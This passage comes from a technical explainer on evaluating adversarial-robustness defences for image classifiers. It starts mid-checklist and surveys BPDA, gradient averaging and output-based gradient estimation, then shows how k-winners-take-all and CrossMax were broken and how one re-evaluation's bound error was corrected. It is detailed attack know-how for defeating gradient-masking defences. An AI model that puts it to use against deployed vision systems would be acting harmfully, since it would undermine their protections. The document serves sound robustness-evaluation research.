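7. Plant adversarial examples and check that the gradient attack finds them much more often than random sampling does.
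8. Write an attack for the particular defence. Use BPDA on the suspect component, and separately transfer adversarial examples from a version of the model without it.
9. Turn the randomness back on, average the gradient over many draws, and classify each resulting image repeatedly. Compare the error rate with that of the unaltered image.
10. Count an image as broken if any valid attack broke it, and report the share that survived them all, together with the number of steps, step sizes, losses and restarts.

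## Recovering a usable gradient: the case of k-winners-take-all

When a pooling or selection layer hides the gradient, an evaluator can try four ways of recovering a usable one, which differ in the obstacles they overcome and the computation they take. One of these, averaging over nearby points, removed almost all the measured robustness of k-winners-take-all, a defence designed to leave attackers without a gradient.

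| Method | Kinks | Jumps | Zero gradients | Computation per attack step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth operation in the backward pass (BPDA) | yes | yes, if the substitute spreads the jump over a range | yes, if the substitute has a slope | one gradient |
| Replacement and transfer | yes | yes, if the two models are very similar | yes, if the two models are very similar | one gradient, plus any retraining |
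| Averaged gradients | yes | partly | no, if the gradient is zero everywhere nearby | one gradient per sampled point |
| Slopes from outputs | yes | yes | yes, if the output changes within the sampled range | often thousands of outputs |

### A smooth operation in the backward pass

BPDA changes only how the attacker computes the gradient:

1. Run the image through the real network and store the values at every layer.
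2. Compute the loss and backpropagate as usual until reaching the problem layer.
3. At that layer, use the derivative of a smooth substitute, evaluated at the stored values.
4. Continue back to the pixels, take a PGD step, and start again with the real network.

Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary PGD step, but Athalye and colleagues found that the attack often needs more steps, because each direction is slightly wrong and the errors have to average out. The human effort of finding a good substitute is usually a greater burden than the computation.

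The real operation has to stay in the forward pass so that the loss and the later layers' values are those of the model under attack. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in the forward pass too, the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective and the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

BPDA can get past a zero gradient because its substitute function has a nonzero slope. For thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" replaced each digit's jump with a ramp that starts at the digit's threshold. For a filter that barely changes the image, the substitute can be the identity, so the gradient passes through the filter unchanged.

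### Choosing the temperature

A common substitute for the maximum of v₁ to vₙ is

m_T = T · log(exp(v₁/T) + … + exp(vₙ/T)),

where the temperature T controls the smoothing. The soft maximum exceeds the true one by at most T · log n. Its derivatives are the softened gradient shares that Wang and colleagues used, with t = 1/T. For the inputs 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47, whose true maximum is 0.50, the results are:

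| Temperature | Soft maximum | Shares of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.871 | 0.254, 0.251, 0.249, 0.246 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.289, 0.261, 0.236, 0.214 |
| 0.01 | 0.504 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000, 0.000 |

At T = 0.001 the approximation is nearly perfect, but the gradient is again that of the hard maximum. At T = 1 all four inputs get nearly equal shares of the gradient, but inputs that don't matter would also get large shares. An input of 0.10 would get two thirds of the winner's share, although it would have to rise by 0.40 to affect the maximum.

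High temperatures can harm the attack because it then follows the gradient of a function very different from the maximum. The overshoot itself is harmless, since BPDA keeps the true maximum in the forward pass. A sensible temperature is comparable to the gaps between inputs that the attacker can close within the perturbation bound. These gaps vary between layers and images, so it helps to try several temperatures and count an image as broken if any of them works.

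A layer that keeps some values and sets the rest to zero needs a different substitute. One option is to multiply each value y by a soft gate

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(y − θ)/T)),

where θ lies halfway between the smallest value the layer keeps and the largest it drops. With θ held fixed, the derivative of y · s is

s + y · s(1 − s)/T.

The first term is a softened version of the hard derivative, which is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser. The second represents the jump, spread over a range roughly T wide. For y = 0.50 and θ = 0.495, the two terms are 0.51 and 1.25 at T = 0.1, 0.62 and 11.75 at T = 0.01, and 0.99 and 3.32 at T = 0.001. At T = 0.0001 the second term is nearly zero, and the attacker again cannot tell from the gradient that a small decrease in y would remove it from the output.

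For operations that sort, an attacker can use Blondel and colleagues' soft versions in the backward pass. A cruder substitute may be enough when the sorting step only combines a few predictions. In CrossMax, for example, an attacker can replace that step with a plain mean.

### Replacement and transfer

An attacker can also remove the layer or replace it with a smooth one, rather than approximate its derivative. The attacker uses this altered model for both the forward and backward passes, then tries the resulting images on the real model. No gradient passes through the original layer, so its kinks, jumps and flat regions don't interfere with the attack. Whether the images fool the real model depends on how similar the two models are.

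If the altered model keeps the original weights, the attack needs only the computation of ordinary PGD plus one run of the real model to check each image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that was broken this way. The defence's last operation computed log(exp(y)), which equals y but gave numerically unstable gradients. Removing that operation was enough to break the defence.

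Transfer is much weaker between separately trained networks, even with the same architecture, because their internal representations can differ greatly. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and transfer alone will rarely refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

Attacks computed on a copy with the same weights can still fail against the full network if the copy lacks a component that changes the image. Pintor and colleagues tested a network that compresses images with JPEG before classifying them. Examples computed without the compression left accuracy at 74% with DeepFool and at 51% or 70% with Auto-PGD, depending on the loss. DeepFool's examples lie close to the class boundary, so the slight change from compression can move them back across it. When Pintor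 and colleagues used BPDA for the compression step and maximised the network's confidence in a wrong answer, accuracy fell to about 1%.

### Averaging gradients over nearby points

The gradient at one point may describe the loss only in a tiny region around it, so the attacker can instead average the gradients at M random points near the current image and step in that direction. This is EoT applied to random shifts of the input. It takes M gradient computations per step, but the attacker doesn't need to know which layer masks the gradient.

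At a kink, averaging gradients over random shifts has much the same effect as using a soft maximum. Suppose two inputs to a max pool are 0.50 and 0.49, and the shifts add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. The first input is larger at about 76% of the sampled points and the second at 24%, so the average derivatives of the pool's output with respect to them are 0.76 and 0.24. The size of the shifts acts like the temperature in a soft maximum.

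Averaging cannot recover anything from gradients that are all zero, and it can go wrong at jumps. Consider the loss

L(x) = −x + 0.2 · ⌊10x⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The loss falls with a slope of −1 almost everywhere but jumps up by 0.2 at each multiple of 0.1, so over longer distances it rises at a rate of 1. Every gradient is −1, and so is the average of any number of them. An attacker who wants to raise this loss would confidently go the wrong way.

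In a selection layer, averaging gradients weights each value by the fraction of points at which it wins. The average leaves out the effect of a value entering or leaving the set of winners, which is the second term in the derivative of the soft gate. How much this matters depends on whether the jumps tend to have the same sign as the slopes between them, and the only way to find out is to try the attack.

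### Slopes from outputs alone

The difference between the outputs at two points includes any jumps between them. In the example above, the loss is −0.05 at x = 0.05 and 0.25 at x = 0.35, so the slope between those points is +1, which gives the correct long-range direction. Comparing outputs also works on locally flat functions. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended network that rounds its logits very finely. Its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, but its outputs change over slightly longer distances.

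Measuring the slope for one pixel value at a time would take 6,144 outputs for a single gradient on CIFAR-10, two for each of the 3,072 values. Attackers usually change all the pixels at once in N random directions δ₁ to δ_N, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and compute

g = 1/(2σ²N) · Σ δⱼ · [L(x + δⱼ) − L(x − δⱼ)].

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, the mean of L over random points around x. The smoothed loss has a gradient everywhere, even where L jumps. If σ is too small, both points of a pair may lie on the same plateau, and if σ is too large, the estimate reflects the loss at images far outside the perturbation bound.

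The random directions also add noise. If the loss is exactly linear in the d pixel values, the cosine similarity between the true gradient and an estimate from N pairs of outputs is roughly √(N/(N + d + 1)). On CIFAR-10 that is 0.18 for 100 pairs, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.87 for 10,000. Computing an output takes less work than computing a gradient because it needs no backward pass, but a good estimate requires thousands of outputs at every attack step. Jumps in the loss add further noise.

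### A layer designed to defeat gradients

Xiao and colleagues proposed k-winners-take-all, or k-WTA, as a replacement for ReLU throughout a network. The layer keeps the k largest of its N values and sets the rest to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest values, and 0 otherwise.

K-winners-take-all is selection rather than pooling in the narrow sense, because its output has as many positions as its input. Each layer keeps a fixed fraction γ of its values, which determines k. In the version with the best reported results, γ is 0.1, so a layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values keeps 6,553 of its 65,536 values. Values are ranked across the whole layer, so a change in one corner of the image can determine whether a value in the opposite corner is kept.

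The designers aimed to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to eliminate them, citing evidence that accurate classifiers may always have some. They knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defences that relied on hiding gradients. But they argued that those gradients could still be approximated, whereas the gradient of a k-WTA network is undefined at densely spaced points.

They argue that gradients can still train the network, even though it defeats gradient attacks, because the jumps are dense when the image changes but sparse when the weights change. They prove that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, different training images have entirely different sets of winners, as long as no two images point in nearly the same direction. Training can then adjust the weights for one image with little effect on the others. In practice the sets overlap somewhat, but the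 training loss adds up over many images, so a jump for a few of them hardly changes the total. In their experiments, the loss changed smoothly as training adjusted the weights.

An attacker works on one image, so has no such sum to smooth the loss. But the attacker can create one by adding up the loss at many points around the image, as the averaging and output-based methods do.

### What the first theorem proves

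The theorem on dense jumps concerns a single layer with m inputs, l outputs, normally distributed random weights and no biases. Multiplying the whole input by a positive number leaves the winners unchanged, so the theorem measures only the part of a change perpendicular to the original input x. Let β be the square of this perpendicular distance divided by the square of the length of x. If

l ≥ C · (m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ))

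for a sufficiently large constant C, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, every input at relative squared distance β or more from x has a different set of winners. The wider the layer, the smaller the change that is certain to alter the set.

The networks that Xiao and colleagues tested fall far short of this condition. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 30, and changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves it by about 1.74, which makes β about 0.0034. With m = 3,072 and γ = 0.1, the layer would need roughly 140 million outputs even if C were 1. The widest layer in their ResNet-18 has 65,536. Later measurements showed that winners do change much sooner than the theorem guarantees, but the proof does not establish this for these networks.

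The theorem also concerns only the set of winners. A change in that set may not change the predicted class, so the theorem doesn't limit how many adversarial examples exist or how close they are to the image. It supports a claim about the attack, namely that a gradient is valid only in a small region.

### The argument against BPDA

Xiao and colleagues gave two reasons for expecting BPDA to fail. They knew of no smooth approximation to a k-WTA network. Even if someone found one for a single layer, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would build up across layers until the estimated gradient was useless.

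The second reason is partly convincing. Thermometer encoding has one non-differentiable operation at the input, whereas a ResNet-18 has 17 activation layers. But a gradient can be quite wrong and still be useful. Suppose each layer's substitute reduced the cosine similarity with a good attack direction by a factor of 0.9. After 17 layers the similarity would be about 0.17, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction in 3,072 dimensions. An attack with many steps could still make progress. This is only a rough model. Tramèr and colleagues left the search for a smooth version of k-WTA as an exercise for the reader.

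The argument covers only attacks that approximate the network layer by layer. Sampling around the image treats the network as a whole, so errors cannot build up from one layer to the next.

### The reported robustness

On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.031, Xiao and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps and three other gradient attacks for up to 20 steps each. Without adversarial training, the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks was 13.1% with k-WTA and 0.0% with ReLU. With adversarial training, it was 50.7% with k-WTA and 43.6% with ReLU. (Tramèr and colleagues quote the 50.7% as 50.0%.) k-WTA lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.6 points without adversarial training and 4.6 points with it.

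The same pattern appeared with other training methods, two other architectures and two other datasets. On MNIST, with a perturbation bound of 0.3, a k-WTA network without adversarial training kept 62.2% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, while the ReLU network fell to 0%. k-WTA also did better than local winner-take-all, an older layer that keeps only the largest activation in each small group and is discontinuous in the same way.

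The designers looked for one known sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, and did not find it. But their black-box attacks were all transfer attacks, and the kind they considered strongest used examples computed on a separately trained copy of the same network. This attack left the adversarially trained k-WTA network with 67.2% accuracy, so the gradient attacks looked stronger, but only because attacks transfer badly between k-WTA networks.

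Tramèr and colleagues also object that the evaluation included no attack that queries the network directly, no plot of accuracy at different perturbation bounds, and no restarts, which can often lower accuracy by ten points or more. They also note that two of the attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner, minimise the Euclidean size of the change, so they should do much worse than PGD when the bound limits each pixel. In several cases these attacks came within a few points of PGD, which suggests that PGD was doing badly.

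The headline figures are also the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Counting an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeded on it could have lowered them considerably, because attacks that succeed by luck tend to break different images.

### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD on the released defence for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated strongly throughout, with no reliable progress, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They report no accuracy for this run, so it is not known how much the longer attack alone would have lowered it.

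They then plotted the difference between the correct class's logit and the next highest logit as the image moved in a random direction. The difference stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, held there, and jumped again, within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range. The original PGD attack moved each pixel value by 0.3% of the range per step. A single step therefore carried the image across several plateaus, but the gradient was correct only for the plateau where the step began.

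The final attack drew 20,000 random perturbations at every step, in opposite pairs, with a standard deviation of 8/255. That standard deviation is more than 30 times the range of the plot, so the gradient estimate reflected the trend across many plateaus. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network without adversarial training and 0.16% for the one with it.

| Network | No attack | Transfer from a separate copy | Best gradient attack by Xiao and colleagues | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
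|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 4.8% | 0.0% | not tested |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3% | 71.2% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 61.6% | 43.6% | not tested |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The paper is unclear about what the attack averaged. Its formula adds up gradients at the sampled points, but the surrounding text describes a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from differences between outputs. These two methods can give different results on a network with jumps. If the attack used outputs, 10,000 pairs is a plausible number for a CIFAR-10 image, since on a linear loss the estimated gradient would have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the true one. The ambiguity matters when choosing a method for another selection layer, but it does not affect the refutation, because anyone can check the adversarial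 examples on the real network.

The attack evaluated the network two million times per image, 5,000 times as often as the 400-step run. An evaluator could run it on a few hundred images but would struggle to run it on a full test set. An attack that used a good smooth substitute for k-WTA might need far less computation.

The low figure for the adversarially trained network means that k-WTA made adversarial training worse. The ReLU version kept 43.6% accuracy in the original tests. A stronger attack would probably lower that a little, but adversarially trained ReLU networks have held up well under years of attacks. k-WTA probably did worse because Xiao and colleagues generated the training examples with eight steps of PGD on the k-WTA network itself. Its gradients were of little use, so the network learned to resist a weak attack, as happened with thermometer encoding.

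### Why more steps were not enough

The 400-step run broke more images by chance, which showed that the attack had not converged, but it could not show how far the reported accuracy was from the true value. Plain PGD might have gone on breaking images this way for thousands of steps. Averaging gradients let the attack follow a trend that persisted from one step to the next, and 100 steps were then enough to break nearly every image.

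Pintor and colleagues separated some of these effects in their own test of k-WTA on 100 images. On 23 of them, the original attack had found an adversarial example and then moved away from it. Keeping the best image it found would therefore have lowered accuracy from 67% to 44% without any extra steps. Auto-PGD lowered accuracy to 35% with one loss and 28% with another.

The repaired attack averaged over 2,000 random points, took more steps and kept the best image, leaving accuracy at 9%. Because all three changes were made at once, the test does not show how much averaging helped. The remaining gap to 0.16% could come from using a tenth as many samples, from differences between the networks, or from the small number of images.

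The test with planted adversarial examples supports the same conclusion. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the original k-WTA evaluation failed this test, finding the planted examples in fewer than 95% of cases, while the stronger attack passed. An evaluator could have used the test to learn that 40 steps of PGD were inadequate before anyone had designed a better attack.

### Attacks without the network's gradient

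Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested in *Beware the Black-Box* whether k-WTA helps against an attacker who doesn't know the network, even if it offers no protection against one who does. The attacker started with some or all of the original training images and trained a substitute network on the defended network's answers, as in the attack by Papernot and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, k-WTA did about as well as an undefended network or slightly worse in almost every case.

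The slight disadvantage on CIFAR-10 may not be due to k-WTA, since the defended network was a little less accurate to begin with. They attribute this lower accuracy to differences between two software libraries. They also left out adversarial training to measure the effect of k-WTA alone. Their result conflicts with the high accuracies Xiao and colleagues reported under transfer attacks. A substitute trained on the target's outputs probably imitates it better than a copy trained separately on the original labels.

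Researchers use the same two kinds of attack on models that have no ordinary gradient. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) examines classifiers that turn each pixel into bits by comparing it with thresholds. It first applies random changes to MNIST digits to measure how often pixels cross a threshold by accident. It then tests whether an attacker can cause such crossings deliberately, using transfer from a substitute model and simulated annealing, a search that needs only the target model's outputs.

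## CrossMax: a sorting step credited with robustness

CrossMax sorts and selects values only once, at the end, to combine several predictions into one, whereas k-winners-take-all selects values in every layer of a network. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced CrossMax as part of a defence that also adds random noise to the image and takes predictions from many layers. The defence appeared to match or beat the best adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack, in some versions without any adversarial training. Most of this robust accuracy disappeared when other researchers adapted their attacks to the sorting step and the noise.

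### Noisy copies and many layers

The defence first makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. It shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and adds random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, several times the usual perturbation bound. The defence then enlarges the copies to a common size and stacks them, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of 3.

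Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this idea from human vision. The eye makes small involuntary movements and sees more sharply at the centre than at the edges, so people recognise an object from many slightly different views. An attacker would have to fool the network on all the views together, which is harder than fooling it on one, but the views are not independent. If an attacker brightens a whole 8 × 8 block by 8/255, the corresponding pixel of the smallest copy becomes brighter by the same amount.

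The defence also uses predictions from inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a separate linear classifier on the internal values of each layer to produce logits from that layer. They then attacked the final output of a ResNet-152 on 128 CIFAR-10 images. The attack fooled the last few layers, but most earlier layers still predicted the correct class. When they attacked individual layers instead, examples that fooled an early layer rarely fooled the middle or late ones, and vice versa.

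They concluded that combining the layers would force an attacker to fool many of them at once. But each of these attacks targeted a single output, so the experiments show that fooling one layer seldom fools the rest by accident, but not how hard it is to deliberately find a perturbation that fools most of them.

### How CrossMax combines predictions

The usual way to combine predictions is to average the logits. Fort and Lakshminarayanan objected that an attacker can then concentrate on one predictor and push its logit for a wrong class so high that it dominates the average. They borrowed a remedy from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so raising the winning bid doesn't raise the price. CrossMax similarly uses the k-th highest score, which one overconfident predictor can't set by itself.

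CrossMax has three steps:

1. Subtract each layer's largest logit from all of that layer's logits. The layer's favourite class now has the value 0 and the other classes are negative.
2. For each class, subtract the largest value that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, sort the values from all the layers and return the k-th highest.

The model predicts the class with the highest score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan set k to 2 or 3 for the layers of one network and used the median for separately trained networks of similar quality.

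Here is an example with three layers, three classes (A, B and C) and k = 2:

| Layer | Logits for A, B, C | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −1.5 |
| 2 | 4, 4.5, 1 | −0.5, 0, −3.5 | −0.5, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 6, 2 | −5, 0, −4 | −5, 0, −0.5 |

The second-highest values in the last column are −0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C, so the model predicts B.

Class C ties with class A, although its average logit is 1.0 and A's is 3.3. The tie arises because step 2 turns each score into the gap between a class's best layer and its k-th best. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted to reward classes that do consistently well across layers, but classes that do consistently badly can also score high. If all three layers had given C the value −5 after step 1, its score would have been 0, the same as B's.

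The subtractions account for much of the measured gain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested an ensemble of ten networks on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. The ensemble kept 22% accuracy with both subtractions in the order above. It kept 4% with only step 1 or no subtraction, and 0% with only step 2 or with the order reversed.

### What the gradient leaves out

The gradient of CrossMax follows from its definition. The derivation below is not taken from a published analysis. Let a(l, c) be the value of class c in layer l after step 1. For a given class, let p be the layer with the highest value and q the layer with the k-th highest. The score of the class is then

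s(c) = a(q, c) − a(p, c).

No score can be above 0. If at least k layers rank a class first, both terms are 0, and they stay at 0 under any change too small to alter those rankings. The derivative of that class's score with respect to every pixel is therefore zero.

The gradient for any other class comes from at most two layers, p and q. If at least one layer ranks the class first, a(p, c) is constant too and only layer q contributes. In a model with 54 layers, the attacker therefore gets information from only one or two layers per class at each step.

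The minus sign causes a further problem. An attacker who follows the gradient to raise a wrong class's score pushes that class up in layer q but down in layer p, the layer where it is closest to the top score. If the correct class has the top score in layer p, this step strengthens the correct class there.

Suppose B is the correct class in the example. The table gives the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit, first with CrossMax and then with a plain mean. The attacker raises logits with positive derivatives and lowers those with negative ones.

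| Layer | CrossMax: A, B, C | Mean: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.077, −0.085, 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.274, 0, −0.274 | 0.077, −0.085, 0.008 |
| 3 | 0, −0.274, 0.274 | 0.077, −0.085, 0.008 |

With the mean, the attacker lowers B and raises the other classes in every layer. With CrossMax, layer 1 contributes nothing. In layer 2, B leads A by only 0.5, but the derivative for B is zero because the contributions from A and C cancel.

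The CrossMax gradient is still useful to the attacker in this example. Following it raises A in layer 2, and once A overtakes B there, two layers rank A first and the model predicts A. CrossMax has kinks but, unlike k-winners-take-all, no jumps, so any jaggedness in the loss must come from switches between layers, the noise or the network itself.

The defence has some logic, because a class that k layers rank first can be tied but not beaten. If k = 3 and all seven layers rank the correct class first, an attacker has to change the top class in at least five layers before another class scores strictly higher. A tie can come sooner. If four layers rank the correct class first and three rank the same wrong class first, both classes score 0, and the software's rule for ties decides the prediction. The difference between the two scores then has a gradient of zero, which gives no direction to an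 attack that uses this difference as its loss.

An attacker can avoid all this by using the gradient of the mean instead.

### The reported accuracy

Fort and Lakshminarayanan mostly used a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet classification, which they trained further on noisy stacks of CIFAR images. The table gives their models' accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
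|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Noisy copies, CrossMax over the layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined with CrossMax | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Best RobustBench entry they cited | 73.7% | 42.7% |

The light adversarial training used one-step attacks for only a few passes through the data. If these figures were right, the defence would have beaten the best adversarially trained networks with a fraction of the computation.

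Even taking the reported accuracy at face value, the evidence for the CIFAR-10 record was weak. The 78.1% represents 100 images out of 128, so its standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the 4.4-point lead over the best leaderboard entry. The CIFAR-100 lead was larger and came from 512 images.

The final tests used AutoAttack's settings for randomised models, which average the gradient over several draws of the noise but leave out Square Attack. Tests during development used all four standard attacks. None of these attacks replaces the sorting step with a smooth one.

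The model's randomness also complicates the figures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the network's accuracy when it classifies the attacked images again. For a single CIFAR-100 network, their table lists 30.1% after the second attack but a headline figure of 46.3%. Many images that fooled the network during the attack probably did not fool it when it drew fresh noise. Classifying them again is a reasonable way to discount lucky successes, but the 16-point gap suggests that the attack had brought many images close to the border with another class, and a better attack might have pushed them across it.

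The comparison with the leaderboard was informal. RobustBench's rules, reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, admit only models that generally have non-zero gradients and use no randomness when they classify an image. The defence adds random noise, so it would not have qualified. The rules exist because AutoAttack is less reliable on models that break them.

### The case against gradient masking

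Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered whether CrossMax might be masking gradients by accident. In a lightly adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, they replaced the final sorting step, which takes the k-th-highest value, with a mean. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 39.1%, or to 40.6% with both subtraction steps also removed. They argued that if the sorting step had been masking the gradient, removing it would have caused a critical loss of accuracy.

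That argument has two weaknesses. The noise could have masked gradients in all three versions, in which case 40% is itself too high. The 19-point drop is also compatible with masking, because the version with the mean may have been only easier to attack, not less robust. To find out, an evaluator has to attack the version with the mean and then try the resulting images on the version with sorting.

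Fort and Lakshminarayanan also proposed that a model will be robust if the attacks on it make sense to people. Attacks on an ordinary network usually produce something like random noise, but attacks on this defence produced recognisable changes. Over 400 gradient steps, a pear turned into two apples and a cloud into a snowy mountain. Starting from a plain grey image, the same method produced recognisable pictures of the target classes.

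The pear and the cloud needed changes of up to 128/255, 16 times the usual bound of 8/255. Gradients that produce a picture of an apple over hundreds of large steps may still be a poor guide to the nearest misclassified image within the usual bound. The pictures are good evidence that the network had learned features that people also use, but weak evidence about how many adversarial examples lie close to an image.

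### CrossMax on ten ordinary networks

In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Jordan ran the missing test on CrossMax alone. He trained ten networks and combined them both with CrossMax and as a standard ensemble. He then used PGD to compute adversarial examples against each ensemble and tested both ensembles on both sets.

| Attack computed on | CrossMax ensemble | Standard ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CrossMax ensemble | 77.8% | 78.4% |
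| Standard ensemble | 2.2% | 2.4% |

Attacks using CrossMax's own gradient caused few misclassifications on either ensemble. Images made with the standard ensemble's gradient fooled almost everything, including the CrossMax ensemble, which had seemed to keep 77.8% accuracy. True robust accuracy on those images is at most 2.2%, and CrossMax added almost nothing to it.

The derivation above explains why the attack failed. On most unaltered images, nearly all ten networks agree on the correct class, so that class's median score is constant at 0. For each wrong class, the gradient comes from at most two networks, and in one of them it pushes the wrong class down.

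Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported a much lower accuracy for their own ten-network ensemble, about 17% by Jordan's account. Jordan suggests that their attack, a targeted form of Auto-PGD, partly overcame the masking. If so, this stronger standard attack exposed most of the problem but still gave an accuracy well above the true one.

Jordan tested ten separate networks, so the result can't show how robust the complete defence is. The noisy copies and the predictions from different layers might have added some robustness.

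### The complete defence

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) attacked the complete defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They first looked for signs of masking. Plots of the loss around test images showed an irregular surface, and the attack found planted adversarial examples in only 60% of cases, below the 95% that Zimmermann and colleagues had required. Either result casts doubt on the original evaluation, but neither shows how much of the problem comes from the noise and how much from CrossMax.

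They then tried several attacks on 100 images from each dataset. These are the figures from the corrected version of their paper, all at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a copy with a mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Repaired attack | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| Repaired attack, 1,000 steps | 13.8% | 15.9% |
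| Best combined attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Even plain PGD lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, by 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so this reversal is itself a warning sign. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because the attacks also differ in other ways.

The transfer attack is the most informative about the sorting step. It lowered accuracy by 21.4 points more than PGD did on CIFAR-10 and by 12.4 points more on CIFAR-100. Replacing CrossMax with a mean while computing the attack, as Jordan had done, found adversarial examples that 500 attack steps on the real model had missed.

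The transfer attack alone still left accuracy at 32.6% and 22.2%. The repaired attack reduced accuracy further by also averaging the gradient over many random draws to deal with the noise. A model that masks gradients in more than one way can therefore withstand an attack that overcomes only one of them. An evaluator who stopped after the transfer attack would have reported accuracy two or three times too high on CIFAR-10.

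On these images, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at least 50.9 points for CIFAR-10 and 34.3 for CIFAR-100. Because there were only 100 images, the 95% interval around the best attack's result is wide, at roughly 6% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and 9% to 22% on CIFAR-100. Both ranges are still far below the original claims, and the CIFAR-10 range is also far below the 44% accuracy that the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues keeps under AutoAttack.

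### More steps after the repair

Running the repaired attack for 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.1 points on CIFAR-100. With 100 images, those drops amount to one or two images on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100.

The model's randomness could produce differences of this size without any progress by the attack. Suppose ten of the 100 attacked images lie so close to a decision boundary that, because of the noise, each has an even chance of being classified correctly. Accuracy would then vary between evaluations with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over repeated evaluations reduces this variation, but each attack run also depends on its own random draws. The fall on CIFAR-10 may be real, but it is too small to distinguish from random variation.

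The longer run does rule out a large, rapid decline in accuracy. If the repaired attack had still been progressing mostly by chance, as PGD did on k-winners-take-all, many more steps would probably have broken noticeably more images. It seems to have followed a useful direction and broken most of the images it could.

The best combined attack left accuracy 2.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points lower on CIFAR-100, so 13.8% and 15.9% aren't necessarily the true figures. These differences are also small, but they go in the expected direction.

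### The error in the first version

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported accuracies near zero. Those results were wrong because many of the attacked images lay far outside the permitted bound.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the mistake to the way the attack repeated PGD, which it ran for up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly kept every pixel value within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so the changes added up. Fort measured a largest change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. One image from the attack had changed by 83/255, about a third of the full range, and was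 visibly damaged.

Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the perturbation. Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed it by email on December 10, 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence as a workshop poster at NeurIPS 2024. The corrected re-evaluation, with the figures in the table above, followed in February 2025.

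The correction raised the remaining accuracy from near zero to 10.9% and 13.6%. The main finding still held because the corrected attack removed most of the accuracy that AutoAttack had left. But Fort was right to object to the original claim of almost no robustness, which was unsupported.

One line of code can check that an attacked image lies within the bound by computing its largest difference from the original. This check should be separate from the attack, because here the clipping inside each round worked as intended and a test of the PGD function alone would have passed.

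### A stronger model and a reproduction

Fort also argued that the re-evaluation had used a weak version of the defence, taken from a public demonstration notebook. When he attacked a stronger version that combined all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, with perturbations kept within 8/255, it retained more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

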